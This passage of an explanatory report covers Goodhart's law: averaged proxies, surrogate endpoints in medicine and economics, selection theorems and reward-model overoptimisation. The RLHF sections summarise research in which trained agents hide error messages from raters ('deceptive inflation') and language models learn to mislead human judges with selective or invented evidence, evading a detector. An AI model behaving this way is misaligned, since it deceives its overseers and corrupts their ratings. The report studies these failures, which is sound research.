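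Another commenter argued that knowing about Goodhart's law doesn't tell anyone when to stop optimising a proxy. In this example, true utility is m + 2w, the proxy is m, and both attributes draw on a pool that limits m + w to 20. Starting from m = 2 and w = 10, increasing m to 10 raises true utility from 22 to 30. Any further increase in m takes from w, so true utility falls, reaching 20 when m uses the whole pool. The commenter pointed out that even someone who knew the form of the utility and the constraint couldn't tell when to stop without knowing the size of the pool and how much w matters.

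That is right, but a distribution over the size of the pool would be enough. Suppose the size is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 40. Each unit of m adds 1 to true utility while there is slack and subtracts 1 once the slack is gone. The optimiser should therefore stop increasing m when the chance that the slack has run out reaches one half, at m = 20. Its expected utility is then 35, compared with 30 for maximising m and 40 for someone who knows the size of the pool. If w mattered ten times as much as m, the optimiser should stop when the chance reaches one tenth. But the optimiser is now changing w, so it has to know how w will respond to its actions, and records of past behaviour may not show this.

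### Uncertainty about what matters

In the pool example, the designer knew what was valuable. Armstrong's other posts are mostly about designers who don't know this and instead average over possible utility functions, but the mathematics is the same.

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) describes an agent with a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. People care about 105 of them. The agent knows five of these and knows that the other 100 are among the remaining 1,000 variables, but not which ones they are. Spending z on a variable raises it to √z, so returns diminish. An agent that considers only the five known variables raises each to about 14 and leaves the rest at zero.

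If all the variables that matter count equally, the averaged proxy gives each uncertain variable a tenth of the weight of a known one. The best plan raises each known variable to about 8.2 and each uncertain one to about 0.8, spending two thirds of the budget on the uncertain ones. The variables that people care about then add up to 122 on average, compared with 71 for the agent that ignored the uncertain ones. An agent that knew which 100 variables mattered would reach 324, so most of the shortfall remains even with averaging.

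The averaged plan allocates some of the budget to the uncertain variables only because returns diminish. If spending z raised a variable by z, the agent would put its entire budget into the known variables, since a unit spent there would be worth ten times as much as a unit spent on the uncertain ones.

Armstrong then makes some variables 40 times as hard to raise, and the agent leaves them barely above zero. He objects that human value is fragile, so losing one important thing may ruin the rest. He therefore replaces the average of the variables people care about with the lowest of them. The agent still can't observe this minimum, but it can calculate its expected value. When only a few variables are hard to raise, the agent gambles that none of them matters. With 40 such variables, the chance that at least one matters is about 99%, and the agent raises all 1,005 variables roughly together.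 The agent has the same information in both versions, and only the form of the utility function has changed. Knowing how likely each variable is to matter therefore doesn't determine how much harm losing it would do.

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) considers a robot that can stand on a left, middle or right square. Either the left or the right square earns a point per turn, and the robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left and 49.9% to the right. If it maximises the average of the two possible rewards, weighted by probability, it stays on the left forever. Armstrong argues that this is the best rule available, even though the result looks like a typical Goodhart failure. Someone who wanted the robot on the right would have accepted the rule before learning which side was more likely, because a robot that goes back and forth wastes turns in the middle.

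If the reward for each further turn on a square shrinks, even very slowly, and later turns count slightly less than earlier ones, the best policy returns to both squares infinitely often. Armstrong concludes that people fear the extreme outcome because they know their values have diminishing returns, which the examples they study leave out.

The machine-learning researcher Rohin Shah commented that the robot can't learn anything more about its goal, and that if it could, acting on the average straight away would almost always be worse than learning first. The value of perfect information supports this, because the robot's expected score is 0.501 points a turn and would be 1 if it knew the answer, so it should be willing to spend many turns finding out.

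Armstrong also describes the conditions under which he thinks averaging is safe. The agent must average over all the candidate utility functions instead of adopting the most likely one, and must put them on a common scale so that a candidate with very large values doesn't dominate. The utility functions must include any diminishing returns. The ideal utility function must be among the candidates, and the agent must not give it a lower probability for being complicated. He considers this last requirement the hardest to meet, because learning methods often favour simple hypotheses and human values are probably not simple.

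Demski doubts that including the true utility function with a reasonable weight would be enough. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, and an action gains one unit under 99 of them but loses 50 under the true one. The average gain is 0.49, so the optimiser takes the action. Demski reckons that a candidate needs a weight above one half to be guaranteed any consideration. Armstrong replied that this holds only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If losing something essential lowers utility by 100 units instead of 50, the average turns negative and the optimiser does not take the action.

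Both are right about their own cases. If the weights are real probabilities, the 50-unit loss is the bad outcome of a gamble worth taking. But a designer who spread the weights evenly for lack of anything better can't be sure the gamble was worth taking. Demski adds that the plausible candidates probably agree on much, since they all have to fit the same evidence about what people want, and this would make such extreme sacrifices less likely.

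In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong argues against the more cautious approach of ignoring the probabilities and maximising the worst case. His reason is that a designer with good grounds to expect the worst-case rule to work better can build those grounds into the average the agent maximises, so that the agent can weigh them against other gains. The quarter disc supports him in one respect. The worst possible w is zero at every m, so a designer who maximises the worst case of m + w maximises m alone, just as she would if she didn't know that w mattered. She guarantees herself 1.41 but gives up 0.17 in expectation.

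One commenter thought planning for the worst case could still be right if an opponent chooses the unknowns, as when an enemy decides where to lay landmines along a route. The probability of meeting mines then depends on how the driver chooses a route, so a fixed distribution no longer describes the unknowns.

Armstrong accepts that averaging will not help if all the candidates leave out something important. If an AI system's goal refers only to world GDP and human survival, no function of those two will make human happiness part of that goal. The averaged proxy can account for an attribute that nobody can measure, provided that someone has listed it and has some idea of how it varies.

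## What if optimising changes the distribution of what is not measured?

The averaged proxy is the best guide for a parent who picks a school from a list without changing any of the schools. But when an optimiser also controls the unmeasured attribute, the averaged proxy can be a worse guide than the raw score, as the quarter disc shows.

When chance sets w, the averaged proxy m + ½√(2 − m²) peaks at m ≈ 1.265, where its value of 1.58 equals the average true utility. An optimiser that sets both attributes will choose the same m, which uses 1.6 of the budget of 2. The remaining 0.4 could raise w to 0.63, but the averaged proxy depends only on m, so raising w does not increase it. If resources have any other use, the optimiser will put none into w, and the true utility will be 1.265.

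| Function maximised | m | True utility if chance sets w | True utility if the optimiser spends nothing on w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m | 1.414 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Averaged proxy | 1.265 | 1.58 on average | 1.265 |

Maximising m alone would have given 1.41. The averaged proxy does worse because it gives up some m to let w vary, but w then stays at zero.

The averaging itself is sound. A designer who knew that the optimiser would spend nothing on w could put w = 0 into the average. The averaged proxy would then be m, and maximising it would give 1.41. She needs to know the distribution of w that results from the optimiser's actions, but her records show how w varied without them.

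### The condition that failed

Let a be any action open to the optimiser. The records remain a reliable guide if

P(w | m, a) = P(w | m) for every a.

In words, the unmeasured attributes must have the same distribution at a given m whether m arose in the ordinary way or someone raised it deliberately. This report calls it the *stability condition*. If it holds, the expected true utility of an action is

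E[u | a] = E[ E[u | m, a] | a ] = E[ A(m) | a ],

where A(m) is the averaged proxy. So the action with the highest expected averaged proxy also has the highest expected true utility. (It is enough for the average of u at each m to stay the same, even if the rest of the distribution changes.)

Whether the condition holds depends on the action. Suppose true utility is m + w, and in the records w averages 50 among schools that score 60 and 54 among schools that score 70. Going from 60 to 70 should then raise true utility from 110 to 124. A head teacher who recruits better teachers may well get this result, because many schools in the records reached 70 that way. If he instead drills pupils on past papers and w falls to 38, true utility drops to 108. The score is 70 in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which of the two happened.

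The earlier bound of 2δR on the loss from slightly wrong beliefs doesn't help much here. Parents with good records can hope for a small error δ, but if every school now reaches 70 by a method that was rare when the ministry collected its records, δ may be close to 1. The bound is then close to 2R, which is no use because the loss can never exceed R, the whole range of true utility.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

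Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal:

- *Regressional*: an option with a high proxy value probably owes part of it to noise, so its true value tends to be lower than the proxy suggests.
- *Extremal*: the relationship that people observed at ordinary values of the proxy may not hold at extreme ones.
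- *Causal*: the person using the proxy acts on the world, and the action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal.
- *Adversarial*: other agents with different goals change the relationship, often because someone has started to reward them for the proxy.

Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failures. A regressional failure leaves the distribution of w at each m unchanged, so averaging corrects for it. An extremal failure doesn't have to break the stability condition either. The distribution of w at very high m may be unchanged, but nobody has recorded it, or someone has fitted too simple a formula to the ordinary cases. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. The remedy is better data about extreme cases.

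Causal failures break the condition, and they can happen even to someone who understood the original relationship perfectly. A company may have an accurate model of wind speeds across a region, but if it builds enough windmills there, they will slow the wind. Breaking the condition doesn't always cause harm. If a teacher trains pupils in general exam technique, their scores on two tests may become less correlated, but the pupils may still be better off.

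Adversarial failures usually break the condition because the other agent changes something in the world. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. But an agent can also break the condition without changing any of the options. Suppose weak schools pay an agency to draw up the parent's list, and the agency includes only high-scoring schools with a low w. The parent's records then no longer describe the schools she can choose from.

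### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced a version of this problem. Finding out how long cancer patients live can take many years, so trials often measure something that changes sooner, such as tumour size, which is called a *surrogate endpoint*. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a good surrogate. Among patients with the same surrogate value, knowing who received the treatment should not help predict the final outcome. This is the stability condition with the surrogate as m, the treatment as the action, and the outcome in place of true utility.

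*On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) lists three conditions that together guarantee Prentice's criterion. The first is that the treatment can affect the outcome only through the surrogate. The second is that no unmeasured factor influences both the treatment and the outcome, which researchers can ensure by assigning treatments at random. The third is that no unmeasured factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome.

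The first of these resembles the rule that made the nail count a safe guide for buying machines. The last is easier to miss. Suppose each unit of m improves the outcome by 1. Robust patients have m = 1, other patients have m = 0, and robust patients also do better by 2 for other reasons. In the records, patients with m = 1 therefore do 3 units better than patients with m = 0. A drug that raises m by 1 doesn't make anyone robust, so it will improve the outcome by only 1, even though its entire effect passes through m.

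*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes the same point about digital products, warning that estimates based on surrogates can overstate long-term benefits when such a hidden factor is present. A product change may even increase users' engagement in the short term while making them more likely to leave in the long term. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

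### The heart-rhythm trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-documented case of such a reversal. After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. The trial tested whether drugs that suppress these beats would prevent sudden deaths.

It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first checked whether one of three drugs suppressed the extra beats in each patient. By the end of March 1989, they had found such a drug for 1,727 of 2,309 recruits, or 75%. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo. So the trial compared the drugs with placebo only in people whose surrogate had already improved on a drug.

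The investigators stopped the trial of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them had died. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
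| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

Because the patients received their treatment at random, the treated group was unlikely to have been much sicker at the start. The drugs did harm either by suppressing the extra beats or by some other route. The investigators did not know the mechanism. More records on untreated patients would not have revealed the danger, because they would have shown only how survival varies with extra beats in people not taking the drugs.

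Doctors can also overgeneralise CAST's result. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they have often applied it to conditions such as thickened heart muscle, although the trial enrolled only people who had recently had a heart attack. The harm was real in that group, but the trial does not establish how large it would be in other patients.

### The surrogate index

Economists often want to know what several short-term measures imply about a long-term outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets to do this. One comes from an experiment and contains who received a treatment and their short-term measures, but the experiment ends before the long-term outcome is known. The other contains the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, but not who received the treatment. The second dataset is used to estimate the *surrogate index*,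 which is the expected long-term outcome given the short-term measures and people's characteristics before treatment. The index is an averaged proxy with the long-term outcome as true utility.

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether smaller classes help pupils to graduate. In its records, each extra point in mathematics is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher graduation rate, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher rate. In an experiment, smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. The predicted increase in the graduation rate is then 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 4 percentage points.

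This prediction is correct under three assumptions. The experiment must compare like with like, which random assignment ensures. The scores must satisfy Prentice's criterion. A given score must also go with the same outcomes in the records as in the experiment, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) treats the last two as the same kind of assumption. Prentice's criterion requires the link between short-term and long-term outcomes to be the same with and without the treatment, and comparability requires it to be the same in past data and in the new experiment.

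If the link changes, the method still estimates the treatment's effect on the index, but this is no longer its effect on the outcome. With random assignment, the two are related by

true effect = predicted effect + (average surprise with treatment − average surprise without it),

where a surprise is a person's actual outcome minus the value of the index for that person.

The error can make the estimated effect too low or too high. Smaller classes may also improve social skills that the tests miss. If pupils in small classes therefore have a graduation rate 2 points higher than their scores suggest, while other pupils graduate at the expected rate, the true effect is 6 points instead of 4. If a different policy achieves the same gains in scores through test practice, but its pupils have a graduation rate 3 points lower than their scores suggest, the true effect is only 1 point.

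Nobody can estimate this error from the two datasets alone, because the experiment doesn't include graduation and the records don't show who was in a small class. Athey and colleagues prove that such data cannot contradict their assumptions. The problem is serious because, according to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), treatments commonly affect outcomes in ways that bypass the surrogate.

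One way to reduce the error is to measure more. Athey and colleagues describe a firm that judges advertisements by how many people click on them. In its records, which come from informative advertisements, people who click often go on to buy. If the firm switches to clickbait, clicks rise but interest in the product doesn't, so the old relationship between clicks and purchases no longer holds. Also measuring how long people spend on the website will probably reduce the error, since people who clicked on a misleading headline tend to leave quickly. For the same reason, it is harder to teach to several different tests than to one.

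The method did well when tested on a California job-training programme that had run as an experiment at four sites. The researchers set aside the long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and the treatment assignments at the other three. They then used employment, earnings and welfare payments in the early quarters to try to predict the programme's effect at Riverside over nine years. Six quarters of data were enough to come close to the true effect on employment, and the standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

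This is good evidence that the link was stable across four sites running similar programmes, but weaker evidence about a programme whose managers know they will be judged by the index. As far as the check shows, nobody was trying to raise employment in the first six quarters at the expense of later years. A job centre that earned a bonus for employment in those quarters could push people into any job that would last 18 months. Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, and the same concern applies if programmes start to compete on those indices.

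Researchers have recently tried to loosen the assumptions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version for cases with unobserved common causes. *Many Hands Make Light Work* uses the average results of many past experiments in place of records on individuals. These averages show what happened to long-term outcomes when someone deliberately changed the short-term ones, which is closer to what an optimiser needs to know. With ten short-term measurements, a firm needs at least ten past experiments and usually many more.

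### Raters who see only part of the work

The same problem arises when developers train language models on human ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, developers train a reward model on their choices, and the language model learns to score highly on that reward model. The raters may see only part of what the language model did, for instance its final answer but not the web pages it read.

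Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a rater sees an observation, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the output by its expected value under that belief. The rating is therefore an averaged proxy based on the rater's beliefs instead of records. They prove that if comparisons are unlimited and what happened fully determines the observation, standard RLHF favours the behaviour with the highest average rating.

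In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log. The agent can hide error messages. If the software doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. The rater assigns probability p to the second explanation.

To illustrate what can go wrong, suppose that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, a failure with a hidden error −5, and doing nothing 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and every success appears in the log.

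| Behaviour | True value | Average rating if p = 0.1 | Average rating if p = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never try | 0 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Try, and show any error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Try, and hide any error | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.5 |

The belief that p = 0.1 may have been accurate at first, when the agent seldom tried to install the software. But at p = 0.1, hiding errors gets the highest rating, so training produces an agent that always does it. Every silent log now comes from a hidden failure, which makes the correct value of p 1. A rater who still believes p = 0.1 gives an average rating of 2.75 to behaviour worth 0.5. With these numbers, hiding errors is the best-rated behaviour whenever the rater believes p is below 0.8.

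Lang and colleagues also prove that the average rating would equal the true value if the rater knew exactly how the current agent behaves and updated correctly on the log. They call this unrealistic, since someone who knew that much could work out the agent's value without reading any logs.

Their main theorem describes the two forms the failure can take. For any behaviour, the average rating minus the true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Suppose the top-rated behaviour does not have the highest true value, and the behaviour that does is not top-rated. The top-rated behaviour then has a higher average rating and a lower true value than the other, so its rating minus its value must be larger. This means the rater must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

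They call the first case *deceptive inflation*, and hiding errors is an example. The second is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up some true value to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, a doctoral student might spend an hour-long meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan next week's. In the software example, if a rater is too suspicious of short logs, training can favour an agent that produces long logs nobody wants to read.

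Taking the rater's beliefs into account in the learning algorithm may help, but not always. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the rater values those two cases differently. In four small simulations with an artificial rater, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

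### Answers that persuade without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how much training can change what a rating means. The researchers trained two small open models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They then asked people to judge the models' outputs on 250 questions of each kind, from both before and after training.

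For the passages, 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced an output. The researchers took the correct answers from people who had worked without a time limit, and they checked the programs with a much larger set of tests.

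They used two reward models for the passages. The "specific" one was trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and the "general" one on users' votes from a public website that compares chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the human judges' ratings almost as strongly as the judges' ratings correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

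| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. If the share of correct programs had stayed exactly the same, practically all the extra approvals would, by these figures, have gone to wrong programs. Approval was therefore a poorer sign of correctness after training than before, so the stability condition failed. For the passages, approval had never been much better than a coin toss, which would be wrong half the time, and after training on the specific reward the judges did worse than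 that.

Wen and colleagues found that, after training, the model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often and cited invented or selective evidence more convincingly. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that a judge wrote for them. In one case, the judges caught the mistake in the original model's program, which passed 58% of the full set of tests, but missed the mistake in the trained model's program, which passed only 27%.

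As a check, the researchers also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the gap between the reward and correctness caused most of the problem, and that RLHF does not inevitably make wrong answers more convincing.

The experiment differs from the model of partial observation because the judges could have read the whole passage or tested the program more thoroughly if they had had more time. In practice the effect is similar, because a mistake that nobody has time to find is an unmeasured attribute. Judges with an hour per question might have done much better. Much more capable models have since replaced the two in this study, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how often current systems mislead people.

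A developer might try to restore the link by collecting new ratings of the trained model's outputs. This works only if the raters can tell which of the new outputs are wrong. The judges in this experiment were less accurate on the new outputs, even though they spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

Automatic detection didn't solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues tried a method for detecting bad behaviour from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a particular trigger, but it did little better than chance on the model that had learned to write misleading programs through ordinary RLHF.

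## Does selecting harder on the proxy eventually stop helping?

Developers can change a model's answers by training it on human ratings. They can also leave the model unchanged, sample n answers from it and keep the one that the reward model scores highest, which is called *best-of-n* selection. A parent who enrols her child at the highest-scoring of a hundred schools does the same thing. Both can select harder by raising n, the number of options they choose from.

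Suppose a school's true utility is u = m + w, where the measured part m and the unmeasured part w are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest m among 100 schools averages 2.51, and w at that school averages zero, so a parent who picks it gains 2.51 on average over picking at random. A parent who could see u would gain 3.55, because u has a standard deviation of √2. Choosing by m therefore gains 29% less than choosing by u, however many schools there are, but it does no harm on average.

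Selecting on m helps less if schools with a high m tend to have a low w. If E[w | m] = −βm, the averaged proxy is (1 − β)m.

| β | Gain from the best of 10 | Gain from the best of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.77 | −1.25 |

Selection does harm only if β exceeds 1, in which case harder selection does more harm. β is the negative of the correlation between m and w, multiplied by the ratio of w's standard deviation to m's. A correlation can't go below −1, so β can exceed 1 only if w varies more than m.

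The averaged proxy also settles the general case. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write Q(r) for the expected true utility of an option whose proxy score has rank r, where r runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The expected true utility of the best of n is then

∫₀¹ Q(r) · n·r^(n−1) dr.

Q is the averaged proxy as a function of rank instead of score. As n grows, the weight n·r^(n−1) on rank r concentrates near the top, and at n = 64 about half of it is in the top 1%. Selecting harder, by raising n, never hurts if Q never falls as the rank rises. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the result of selection also has at most one peak as n grows.

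When w is random, average true utility in the quarter disc peaks at m ≈ 1.265, and only about 4% of states have a higher m. The average is 1.20 for a random state and about 1.56 for the best of 20 by m. It then falls to 1.54 for the best of 100 and 1.49 for the best of 1,000. With even harder selection it approaches 1.41, so selecting too hard loses part of the gain but is still better than choosing at random.

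### What independence assumes

In most theorems on this question, the proxy is V + X, where V is true utility and X is an error. If the proxy is m and true utility is m + w, where w is what the proxy leaves out, then X = −w. The theorems usually assume that V and X are independent.

The first example above doesn't fit this assumption. Schools with a high total tend to have a high w, so V and X have a correlation of −0.71. For V and X to be independent, w would have to be lower on average at schools with a high m, by just enough that w carried no information about the total. With normal distributions, β would then be between 0 and 1, which already rules out harm.

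We can rescue the example by doubling the scores, which doesn't change which school comes top:

2m = (m + w) + (m − w).

The first bracket is V and the second is the new error. They are independent because m and w are independent normal variables with equal variances. If m and w were independent but had any other distributions, V and the error would be dependent. So in general, assuming that V and the error are independent is a substantial assumption about how the missing attributes vary.

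### Why the tail of the error decides

Suppose half of all schools are worth 0 and the other half are worth 2, and each school's score is its worth plus an independent error. A school that scores 10 is either a good school with an error of 8 or a bad one with an error of 10. To judge which is more likely, a parent needs to know how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 8.

The table gives the chance that a school with a given score is a good one, for three kinds of error. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. Laplace errors become exponentially rarer as they get larger, with density proportional to e^(−|x|). Student's t distribution, with three degrees of freedom, looks like a bell curve but has much fatter tails.

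| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 90% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 88% | 70% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 88% | 52% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is about 66 million times rarer than an error of 8, so a school that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, an error 2 points larger is 7.4 times rarer at any score above 2, so the parent learns nothing more from higher scores. With Student's t errors, an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 98, so a score of 100 shows that the measurement was far off and gives the parent almost no information about the school. Gui and colleagues prove that the same three patterns appear whenever true utility has an upper and a lower limit.

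*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on LessWrong, makes the comparison for true utilities without an upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state the result exactly. They model selection by keeping only options whose proxy value is at least t and letting t grow. If X and V are independent, the expected V of the surviving options returns to its average among all options under these conditions:

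- V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is enormous, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor. Formally, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero for some p above 1.

The companion theorem covers light-tailed errors. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to zero, as it does for normal errors, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, expected V grows without limit as t rises. Heavy-tailed errors are also harmless if V has a sufficiently heavier tail, because the extreme scores then come from V.

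"Catastrophic" in these titles means that selection eventually gains nothing, not that it does unlimited harm. If the error is independent of V, the expected result can't be worse than a random choice, because an option with a higher V needs a smaller error to reach any given threshold and so is at least as likely to pass. Raising the threshold can change the size of this advantage but can't reverse it.

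But selecting harder can still be worse than selecting less, as the last column of the table shows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation doesn't help the goal, from a *strong* form, in which it is counterproductive. They tell the two apart by the correlation between goal and measure among the options that pass a cut-off. For a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, this correlation is zero with exponential errors once the cut-off is high enough, which is the weak form. With power-law errors it turns negative, which is the strong form. As the cut-off rises, the expected goal then increases at first but later falls back to its average without selection, so even in this case selection does no harm compared with picking at random. With a normal goal and normal errors,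 the correlation stays positive and shrinks extremely slowly.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a limit on how selective one can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the goal and the measure have a correlation of ρ, the share of options kept should be at least about √(1/ρ² − 1). That is the top 48% at ρ = 0.9 and the top 14% at ρ = 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict when the goal itself has a heavy tail. In one of their examples, the rule sets the limit at one option in 256, but the goal starts to fall only at around one in four million.

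### When error and value are related

The LessWrong post calls independence a really strong assumption and explains why it fails in real cases. In its example, an AI system writes plans for alignment research and people rate them. Complicated plans are likely to have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to rate, so V and X both vary more among them. Kwa and colleagues also write that independence seems not to hold in practice.

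A more basic objection is that a proxy may fail outside ordinary circumstances, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant. A smiling face normally indicates a happy person, but it would not in a world with far more artificial faces than people. An expert who judges research plans well may misjudge one written to manipulate her. The error in both cases depends on what kind of option the optimiser has found, so it does not resemble random noise added to the true value.

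Light tails don't protect against this. In the earlier example of schools worth 0 or 2, suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for good schools and 2 for bad ones. A school that scores 3 then has a 79% chance of being good. That chance falls to 34% at a score of 5 and 6% at a score of 6, compared with 50% for a random pick. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that when errors are normal and their spread depends on true utility, extreme selection leads to whatever level of true utility has the noisiest scores. In their simulations, selection did worse than a random choice in a case of this kind. In one of the failing cases, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83, so checking how well it ranks options overall would not have revealed the problem.

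Making a proxy more accurate can even make it worse for selection. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy's error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for every option. Expected V then rises without limit as selection gets harder. Now suppose the proxy has no error for options with V above 1 or below −1. It measures the best options perfectly, but almost all the very high scores come from ordinary options with large errors, and expected V does not exceed 1 in the limit.

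Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases where goal and error are not independent. In the first, the two are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error. Selecting harder on the measure then keeps raising the goal, whatever the correlation between goal and error. They call the effect *benign* because the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the measure fades to zero among the selected options. Their condition on the variances guarantees that β is below 1 in the school example.

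In the other case, the goal averages 1 and can't fall below 0, the error has a heavy tail, and worse options tend to have larger errors. As the cut-off rises, the expected goal falls towards 0, its minimum. With one choice of tail, each tenfold rise in the cut-off eventually divides the expected goal by a hundred. A lighter tail makes the fall faster, which is the opposite of the lesson from the independent case.

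El-Mhamdi and Hoang go further with an example in which selecting harder on the proxy lowers the expected goal without limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker for worse options. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser had to actively lower the unmeasured attributes to cause losses this large, whereas this one only picks from existing options. The example requires options that can be arbitrarily bad, which a list of schools doesn't contain.

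*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from this work that the strong form is the plausible default for general-purpose AI systems under strong optimisation. It says the gap between what developers intend and what they train for is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. But the theorems only connect kinds of error to kinds of outcome, and finding out which kinds of error are common requires measurement.

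### Selecting on reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this for language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

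They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. Its unit is the nat. For best-of-n selection it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

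The constants a and b depend on the proxy, and the original model's reward is set to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The gold reward returns to its starting value at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the divergence. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, reaching that point takes far more samples. If the reward peaked at 4 nats, or about the best of 150, it would return to its starting value at 16 nats, or about the best of 24 million. For reinforcement learning, the reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

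In OpenAI's experience with tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of around 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n selection reaches that divergence at about n = 60,000, but it need not peak there, because reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak. Larger proxies gave better gold rewards, but a larger language model peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one.

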